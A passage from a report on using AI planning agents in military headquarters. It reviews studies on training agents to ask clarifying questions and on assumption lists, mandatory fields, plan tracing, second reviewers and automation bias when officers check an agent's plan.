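5. The agent makes 32 attempts at each request. Training makes the choices in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

Comparing attempts at the same request helps separate good questions from good guesses. If a fact is obvious from the request, agents recover it in nearly every attempt, which raises the average score without giving any attempt an advantage. An attempt gains an advantage mainly when the agent asks something useful that was not asked in the others.

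On new requests, the untrained model recovered 27.7 per cent of the hidden facts and the trained model 78.2 per cent, with the same number of questions. When neither could ask questions, they recovered 14.8 and 13.6 per cent, so training improved the questions but not the guessing. In a test with 76 people, participants answered an average of 2.8 questions per picture with the trained agent and 4.9 with the untrained one, and finished in 440 seconds instead of 534. But with the trained agent, each question was about 21 words longer and each answer about 17, so counting questions overstates how much effort participants saved.

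The trained agent was worse at deciding when to stop asking questions. In training it always asked a fixed number, so it was never rewarded for choosing the number well. When Pranav M R and colleagues let it choose, it usually stopped too soon and recovered less.

Elfeki and colleagues gave their agent, a model with 32 billion parameters, a reward of 0.3 for each question that hit a blocker and a penalty of 0.1 for each one that was irrelevant or repeated. At the end, the agent also received a reward equal to the share of blockers it had found. Leaving that final reward aside, asking raises the expected reward if the question has more than a one-in-four chance of hitting a blocker, since 0.25 × 0.3 equals 0.75 × 0.1. A developer who wanted an agent for a busy commander could raise the penalty to 0.9, and the agent would then need to be more than 75 per cent sure that its question would hit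 a blocker.

The training improved recall, precision and the pass rate on held-out tasks. An agent trained only on database tasks also asked better questions on programming tasks, and vice versa. This suggests that some of the skill is general, which is encouraging for planning. But the test sets had only 30 tasks each, and both kinds of task involve writing code. A third method, in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, rewards questions for how much they reduce uncertainty about the user's goal.

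An army could build training material from complete exercise orders by hiding a detail, such as a deadline or a boundary, and rewarding the agent for recovering it. Officers would have to decide how much each detail matters, because an agent rewarded equally for every detail would learn to ask about a radio frequency as readily as about the purpose of the operation.

### How often deployed agents stop to ask

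Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed about 500,000 sessions of ordinary use of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. According to Cosmic, a software company, Anthropic's chart shows that on the most complex tasks Claude Code asked for clarification in 16.4 per cent of turns and users interrupted it in 7.1 per cent.

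Many of the agent's stops had little to do with gaps in the request. Anthropic found that 35 per cent were to offer a choice between approaches, 21 per cent to gather test results or diagnostic information, and 13 per cent to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Others were to ask for passwords or approval.

These figures show that a deployed agent can ask fairly often, and Anthropic says it trains Claude to do so. They do not show whether it asks at the right moments, as the company acknowledges, because nobody knows how many of the requests contained a gap. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or to correct the agent (32 per cent of cases), which is some indirect evidence that it misses gaps. Another product using the same model might ask much more or less often, since the harness affected how often agents asked in AM-Bench. Claude Code's planning mode may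 have made it ask more often.

### Answers in a headquarters

In most of these trials, an agent that asked a good question got a correct answer immediately and without penalty. No brigade staff can guarantee this, so the measured gains are closer to an upper limit than to a forecast of what planning agents would gain.

Pranav M R and colleagues also tested their agent with simulated users who could stop answering at any point, and its recovery of hidden facts fell from 78.2 to 69.1 per cent. Training a second agent with impatient users did not help, since it recovered 65.9 per cent in the same test. In *LHAW*, the agent's instructions described the user as a busy executive, but the simulated user still replied at once. The test therefore shows how an agent behaves when it thinks the user has little time for questions, but not what happens while it waits for an answer.

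Waiting for an answer may be the larger problem. If brigade takes three hours to answer a question about the engineers, the agent has to find everything in its plan that depended on the provisional choice it made in the meantime, and models are poor at abandoning an early guess. Researchers could easily add late answers and lost communications to an existing benchmark by having the simulated user reply 50 steps later, or never.

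An undecided commander is harder to simulate than one who knows what they want. HiL-Bench accepts a blocker only if it has a single clear resolution, and participants in the image study could look at the target picture throughout. The closest test is DRIFT-BENCH, in which Bao and colleagues gave simulated users different temperaments. Agents succeeded 56.6 per cent of the time with "avoidant" users, who resisted giving details and preferred to keep their options open, and about 67 per cent of the time with "rational" ones. But even the avoidant users had a definite goal. A brigade commander who is still choosing between protecting a withdrawal and trapping the enemy has no answer to give, and an agent that has learned to expect one may mistake a vague reply for a decision.

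## Trials and designs for listing assumptions before execution

If brigade cannot answer a question in time, the agent can still list its assumptions for an officer to accept or change before anyone acts. An assumption list records, before execution, every premise in a plan that the order did not supply. It prevents a mistake only if the wrong premise is on the list and a reader recognises it as wrong. Researchers have tested both conditions, though almost always on engineering, software or web tasks.

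### Marking assumptions in an engineering specification

The closest test comes from mechanical engineering. In *From Topology-Optimization Brief to Solver-Checked Release*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave agents 50 written briefs for parts such as brackets and motor mounts. The agent had to turn each brief into a specification of where the part is fixed, what forces act on it and which regions must stay solid or empty. Their system, AgenticTO, then calculates the stiffest shape for a given amount of material. If the agent misreads the brief, a correct calculation can still solve the wrong problem. Forty briefs were complete, seven lacked a fact that changes the design, and three described something impossible that the agent should refuse.

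The table shows the results for GPT-6.1-Sol.

| What the agent could do | Right outcomes | Wrong specifications delivered as finished | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work from the text alone | 37 | 1 | None |
| Use geometry tools | 44 | 6 | None |
| Use the tools and ask about anything | 50 | 0 | 59 |
| Use the tools and tag the source of each value | 42 | 8 | None |
| Use the tools, tag sources and ask only about values tagged as assumed | 47 | 3 | 6 |

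The tools let the agent build the geometry, check it and look at a picture of it. They helped mostly by preventing badly formed specifications. An agent without the tools got 42 right when it could retry after a format error message. With the tools, wrong specifications delivered as finished rose from one to six, partly because the text-only agent could refuse a brief, while the agent with tools was instructed to assume any missing fact and continue. Five of the six errors were guesses at a missing fact. In the sixth, the agent added solid supports that a complete brief had not requested. One error made the part more than twice as flexible as it should have been, and another left almost nothing to carry the load.

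Allowing questions fixed all six errors, but 45 of the 59 questions were about briefs that were already complete. A program with the correct specification answered them, so the perfect score is an upper limit.

Limiting questions to values tagged as assumed removed all 45 of those questions and lost three right outcomes. In each of the three, the agent had tagged the incorrect value as assumed but did not ask about it. The tags show that the agent had noticed the gap, a record that most of the earlier experiments lack. A difference of three briefs in 50 could be chance, but the tags are direct evidence that an agent can label a guess and still act on it.

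The tags also had limited value for a reviewer. When the agent could not ask, all eight wrong specifications had a tag on an item that was wrong, but 25 of the 39 right ones also contained tagged assumptions, even without counting tags on materials. An engineer who reviewed every tagged specification would catch all eight errors but would have to check 33 of the 47 specifications. Free-text warnings were even less useful, because the agent's closing message mentioned an assumption in every run with tools but no tags.

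Claude Opus 5.5 used the tags less often, on seven of its 44 correct specifications. But it tagged one of its three errors, a stiffness value in the wrong units, as stated in the brief. An officer who read only the lines marked "assumed" would miss an error like that.

Yang and Wang wrote the briefs and judged the disputed answers themselves. When one of them repeated the original judging without seeing the other's verdicts, they agreed on 33 of 41 answers. The comparison with orders is also incomplete, because a specification has a separate field for each value, which makes tagging easy. It also records where a force acts but not why, so the trial has no equivalent of an order with a missing purpose.

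### Questions and plans required in advance

The agent in AgenticTO chose its own questions, but a staff can choose them beforehand. *Designing AI Integration* (Noll and McConnell, 2026) describes how students at the Army's Command and General Staff College did this for an intelligence exercise. The group had no intelligence officer, so as 40 reports arrived, it used Claude to judge which of five courses of action the enemy was following.

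One of the group's instruction files covers how Claude should build a table that matches reconnaissance units to the questions they should answer. Under the heading "Required Context Questions", the file lists six things Claude must ask for before building the table if nobody has supplied them: the level of command, the unit's name, the operation's name, any existing order or intelligence estimate, the commander's priority questions and the areas to watch. Under the general instructions for the exercise, Claude should also pause and ask for clarification whenever information is missing, ambiguous or contradictory.

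Any staff could copy these instructions in an afternoon. The six questions cover what the table's template needs, but not deadlines, boundaries or which reconnaissance units are available. Noll and McConnell do not report how often Claude paused, what it asked or what it would have done without the instructions, so their effect is unknown. A fixed question is probably easier for an agent to apply than a general rule about missing information, because the agent only has to check whether it has an answer.

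Better evidence supports requiring a plan before the work starts. *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*, by Chen and Arifuzzaman, introduces DiscRun-Bench, which gives agents raw data files containing hidden traps. In one file, a single cell lists all the companies in a stock index on a given date. An agent that expects one company per cell could produce a normal-looking table that follows one company instead of the index. The benchmark gives separate scores for whether the data are right and whether the agent warned the user about the traps.

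Chen and Arifuzzaman then added a routine in which the model first writes down the goals, the likely input files and the topics its answer must cover. It then does the task, and another call to the model checks the result. If the check fails, the routine either sends the work back with corrections or refers it to a person. With this routine, Claude Haiku 4.5 reported 90 per cent of the traps it was supposed to report, up from 74 per cent, and its average score rose from 0.71 to 0.90. The larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported 85 per cent without the routine.

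The planning step accounted for 57 per cent of the rise in score, and more tolerant handling of badly packaged answers for 48 per cent. Checking and retrying added only 6 per cent, while tasks on which the routine did harm reduced the rise by about 10 per cent. Having the model plan before the task therefore helped far more than having it review its work afterwards. In some of the tasks where results got worse, the plan included the right constraint, but the agent did not follow it and the check did not detect this. AgenticTO's agents similarly tagged assumptions without asking about them.

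The routine did not help two weaker models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4o-mini. Without it, both Claude models nearly always reported problems with units but almost never reported that a file's format differed from its documentation. An agent's assumption list could likewise cover one kind of premise well and regularly omit another, and a staff would learn this only by testing the agent.

The wording of the request also affects the list. *AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) had models identify the assumptions in finished computer programs and scored their answers with F1, the same combination of precision and recall that HiL-Bench uses for questions. In a preliminary test on 30 tasks, a plain request for a list scored 0.41. A more structured prompt, which told the model to go through every decision in the program that the user had not required, name a realistic alternative, and record each one,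 scored 0.59. Asking the model to list the questions it would have asked before programming scored 0.37, because it produced hypothetical questions instead of identifying choices in the code. A staff should therefore not simply tell an agent to "list your assumptions". It could have the agent go through each unit, time and place in the plan and say whether the order required it and what else would have been possible.

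### An assumption list for the Route Blue order

Suppose the agent has planned to protect a withdrawal over the bridge and has placed the battalion on the far bank. Its list might look like this:

| Gap | Value assumed | Source | Effect if false | How to check | Who may decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Protect friendly troops withdrawing west | Agent's guess; the order gives no purpose | Battalion faces the wrong way and leaves a lane open for the enemy | Ask brigade for one sentence of intent | Brigade commander |
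| Deadline | Road closed by 06:00 | Order says "by tomorrow morning"; the hour is the agent's choice | Engineers work in the dark for no reason | Compare with brigade's timetable, then ask | Brigade operations officer |
| Duration | Until the last friendly vehicle has crossed | Follows from the assumed purpose | Battalion leaves too early or runs short of supplies | Ask together with purpose | Brigade commander |
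| Boundary | Battalion may occupy the east bank | One reading of "east of the river" | Battalion enters another unit's area and depends on the bridge for its retreat | Look at brigade's map, then ask | Brigade commander |
| Available forces | One engineer company under battalion command from 20:00 | Only engineer company in the unit list; the time is the agent's guess | Obstacles are late, or another battalion loses its engineers | Call the brigade engineer | Brigade operations officer |

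The source column is especially important for an agent, which may have taken a value from the order, a standing procedure, a software default or its training. Readers could mistake an assumption for a fact if no source were listed, but an entry such as "Only engineer company in the unit list" shows them that nobody has assigned that company.

The last column separates approving the plan from approving the river crossing. A battalion officer may accept the timetable and the obstacles but have no authority to move troops over the river. If the form has only one approval box, signing off on the plan implicitly approves the crossing too.

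The duration depends on the assumed purpose, so the list has to record that link. If brigade replies that it wants to trap the enemy on the west bank, the agent must replace both entries and rethink the boundary, preferably in a new session with a complete order.

Even this list omits the assumption that the bridge can carry the engineers' digging machines, which the plan also depends on. A reader cannot spot the omission from the list alone, however carefully the agent has filled in the columns. None of the trials described here has tested these six columns on a military order.

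### Fields that the agent cannot fill

An agent that overlooks a gap will leave it off the list, so some checks should work whether or not the agent notices the gap. The simplest is to have mandatory fields for the purpose, deadline, boundary and available forces. The harness holds back the plan until each field contains a value from the order or from a named person. The agent must not be able to fill in these fields itself, since an empty field may lead a model to invent an entry.

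AgenticTO offers indirect evidence of what such a block can do. Its software checks specifications against 13 fixed rules, such as that a support must touch the part, and stops the calculation if it finds an error. Yang and Wang tested the rules by planting faults in correct specifications. The software caught 145 of 148 faults of the kinds the rules were written for, but only 21 of 226 that contradicted what the engineer wanted, such as a reversed force. All six wrong specifications from the agent with tools passed every rule, because the agent had filled in plausible values.

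Software can reliably detect an empty field but not a wrong entry, so making a field mandatory helps with missing details but does little for ambiguous ones. For example, "by tomorrow morning" would fill the deadline field unless the form required an hour and an event, such as "06:00, road closed".

Commanders also leave things out deliberately, and a form that required every detail would work against mission command. "Left to the battalion" should therefore be a valid entry. With those few words, the commander can show the agent that the omission was a choice.

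Huang and colleagues advise people with little time to state the limits on the agent first, then the result they want, then the context, because agents seldom ask about limits. That reasoning supports a mandatory field for limits, even though the purpose determines more of the plan. Huang and colleagues did not test the advice, and none of the trials covered here measured the effect of a field that blocks execution until someone fills it in. Yang and Wang suggest a similar rule, that someone must resolve every important assumption before release. They have not tested it either, and they warn that indiscriminate compulsory questions could slow users down without improving the result.

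### Tracing the plan to the order

Another check is to match each unit, time and place in the plan to the line of the order that supports it. Any item without a supporting line goes on the assumption list, even if the agent did not list it.

Yang and Wang tried a simple version on saved specifications. A program checked whether each number that positions something or sets a force appeared in the brief or followed from the brief's numbers by basic arithmetic. Across both models and all the main conditions, it flagged 12 of 32 wrong specifications and only 11 of 332 right ones. In five of those 12, however, the correct specification also contained the flagged number, so the program found the real fault in at most seven of the 32.

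That is a modest catch, but the check takes almost no effort to run and raises few false alarms. Tracing is best at exposing invented details, and it would probably have caught the control-measure names that AI tools made up for the 101st Airborne's brigade. It is much weaker against misreadings. Some of AgenticTO's agents took a number from the brief and applied it in the wrong direction, and the program did not flag the error. A plan that wrongly calls for crossing the river can still cite the words "east of the river" accurately.

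Citations to other sources need more care. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) notes that the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, has no field for marking the result of a tool call as partial. If a database returns only the first 50 units, the agent may treat the one engineer company among them as the only one available. Its citation to the unit list would be correct, but its assumption that the list was complete would remain hidden.

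### Comparing several plans

A staff can also look for unstated assumptions without asking the agent about them, by running it several times on the same order, each time in a new session, and comparing the plans. If three plans put the battalion on the east bank and two keep it on the west, the order probably doesn't specify the boundary. The planners at U.S. Forces Japan used several drafts in a similar way.

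The method works only if the runs differ. If each run independently has an 80 per cent chance of choosing one reading and a 20 per cent chance of choosing another, five runs will include both readings about 67 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8⁵ − 0.2⁵). If the model always chooses the same reading, the staff may take the agreement as confirmation.

AgenticTO's repeated runs suggest that comparing runs would expose some wrong guesses and miss others. In three sets of runs, the agent could use the tools but was not allowed to ask questions. The same six briefs went wrong in all three sets, since most of them lacked a fact that the agent had no way of knowing. For a camera mount with no stated amount of material, different runs exceeded the intended amount by between 33 and 43 per cent, and a comparison would have shown the disagreement. For a gearbox bracket, the runs repeatedly produced a specification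 with almost nothing to carry the load, so a comparison might well have shown agreement on a useless part.

None of the studies here, including Yang and Wang's, compared runs to find assumptions. Using models from different developers should produce more disagreement, though the models may share habits from similar training texts.

### A second reader

The remaining check is to have someone other than the planning agent list the assumptions. This second reader can work from the order or from the finished plan, and will find different assumptions in each.

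*HiddenLens* (Singh, Suman and Patidar, 2026) describes a system that finds vague words in software requirements, states the assumption behind each one and offers an analyst several precise meanings to choose from. For "Doctors can update patient records quickly", it suggests that "quickly" means under half a second. On 312 requirements with 847 labelled assumptions, the system reached an F1 of 0.79, compared with 0.62 for a language model with a plain prompt and 0.46 for a list of suspicious words. A similar tool for military orders would probably flag "by tomorrow morning". It would have more difficulty with a missing purpose, because the order contains no word to flag. There is also a risk that a tired officer will pick 06:00 just because the tool suggests it.

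AssumptionMiner compares a finished program with the request and looks for choices that the request did not require, much as RAND's method starts from the choices in a plan. Wu tested it on 180 programming tasks with 676 listed assumptions, an average of 3.8 per task. The best combination of openly available models scored 0.82 when it only had to name the right kind of assumption, but 0.66 when its description also had to match the actual decision. A staff would need the stricter standard, because an officer has to know that the agent took 06:00 as the hour when the road must be shut, not just that the plan assumes something about timing.

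GPT-4o scored higher, but it had also written the first version of the reference list. Two professional developers checked the 111 assumptions listed for 30 of the tasks and agreed that 110 were valid. Their check does not show how many assumptions the list missed.

In AgenticTO, a reviewing model compared pictures of the part with the brief. Its review led to the repair of one of Claude's four wrong specifications and damaged none of the right ones. GPT-6.1-Sol's specifications had no errors left for it to find. A second model is therefore worth having but far from sufficient. There is even less evidence for using an officer in the same role, and most of it comes from Dewar's experience with outsiders. None of these trials measured how many assumptions an officer can identify in an agent's plan.

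### How well people catch wrong advice

Even a complete list of assumptions doesn't help if the reader accepts every line. The War College team showed automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested for this bias in 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's academy for future officers, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries.

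Cadets and members of the public looked at pictures of aircraft and decided from the shape of the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. When the AI system gave wrong advice on an easier picture, the cadets switched to the wrong answer in an estimated 8.3 per cent of cases and the public in 18.2 per cent. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the experimenters described the adviser as thoroughly tested.

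These results are encouraging, but they probably overstate how well an officer would review a plan. Participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI system's advice, whereas an officer usually sees the agent's plan first. The picture also contained everything participants needed to check the advice, while an order does not contain the missing fact. The measure leaves out people who had already made the same mistake as the AI system, and an officer who shares an agent's assumption is the one least likely to notice it. Kahn and colleagues also could not test errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the system gave no warning, as happens when an agent does not state an assumption. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, so some of the difference between them may come from greater familiarity with AI by 2025.

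A reviewing officer could borrow from the experiment by writing down, before opening the plan, what "east of the river" means, when the road must be shut and what the block is for. Any difference from the agent's list would then stand out. The staff college students had their own view of the evidence, so they noticed that Claude gave less weight than they did to the enemy's bridging equipment. Neither the experiment nor the students' example shows how much writing an answer first would help, but trying it would take only a few minutes.

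*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small experiments on lists of assumptions, conducted with employees of a technology company. In the first, 12 people supervised an agent that worked out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The agent assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, which affected the price, and only two noticed. The screen showed all of the agent's actions, but the record was long and repetitive.

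The second experiment compared three summaries of finished work. One listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, one showed the agent's steps as a flowchart, and one gave evidence for each statement in the answer. When the agent's answer was wrong, people judged it correctly 65 per cent of the time with the list, 39 per cent with the flowchart and 52 per cent with the evidence. They often trusted a wrong answer because the steps looked reasonable. The list took the longest to review, at nearly nine minutes on average. The researchers wrote the summaries by hand and used different tasks for each, so the results are only a rough comparison of the formats.

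If these figures were the catch rate d in the river example, stating the assumption would cost about as much as asking, at 15, with the flowchart, but 10.3 with the list. The form of the review therefore deserves testing, though web tasks cannot establish the catch rate for a headquarters.

The third experiment put requirements and assumptions into a working interface. People found errors faster, but their accuracy hardly improved (a difference of 0.18 standard deviations, too small to establish with 12 people). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. The clarifying questions in Zheng and colleagues' study had a similar effect on reviewers. An assumption list could therefore make a staff quicker and more confident without making it more accurate. A headquarters that adopts one should measure how many planted errors its officers catch with and without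 the list.

### Lists that nobody reads

The list may be too long to be practical. Wu's two developers each took roughly four hours to check 111 assumptions, or about two minutes per assumption. At that rate, an officer would need almost an hour to check 25 assumptions, in a headquarters that may have less than a day to produce the whole order. Yang and Wang's tags were attached to so many correct specifications that a busy engineer might soon stop looking at the tags.

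The list can be shorter because most assumptions carry little risk. If each of the five lines in the Route Blue table has an expected loss of 20, and each of twenty choices between supply tracks has an expected loss of 0.5, the five lines account for 100 of the total 110. An officer who reads only those five covers 91 per cent of the expected loss in a fifth of the time it would take to read all 25. One participant studied by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wanted assumptions in order of importance for much the same reason. AssumptionMiner marks each assumption red, amber or green for severity, but none of Wu's three research questions concerns whether the colours help.

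Different parts of the list can also go to different people. The brigade commander needs to see the purpose, the duration and the boundary, and the operations officer can settle the deadline and the engineers. The supply tracks can stay in the working file, where anyone can look them up if something goes wrong.

If the agent ranks the assumptions, it may put one that the plan depends on near the bottom, and an officer who stops after five lines will miss it. Shorter lists make this problem worse. Rare, serious assumptions are also the hardest to extract. In Wu's tests, assumptions about security, such as a weak method of storing passwords, appeared in only 3 per cent of tasks, and the open models scored about 0.5 on them, compared with nearly 0.8 overall. This estimate is rough because there were only five such assumptions.

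The commander's list of decisions to refer upwards can reduce this risk. Any assumption that affects one of those decisions, such as a river crossing or the use of another unit's troops, would go to the top of the agent's list, however the agent ranked it. The harness can find many of these assumptions without the agent's help, for example by checking whether a planned route crosses the river on the map. An officer could also read a few assumptions at random from the bottom of each list. If these turned out to be serious, the staff would know not to rely on the ranking.
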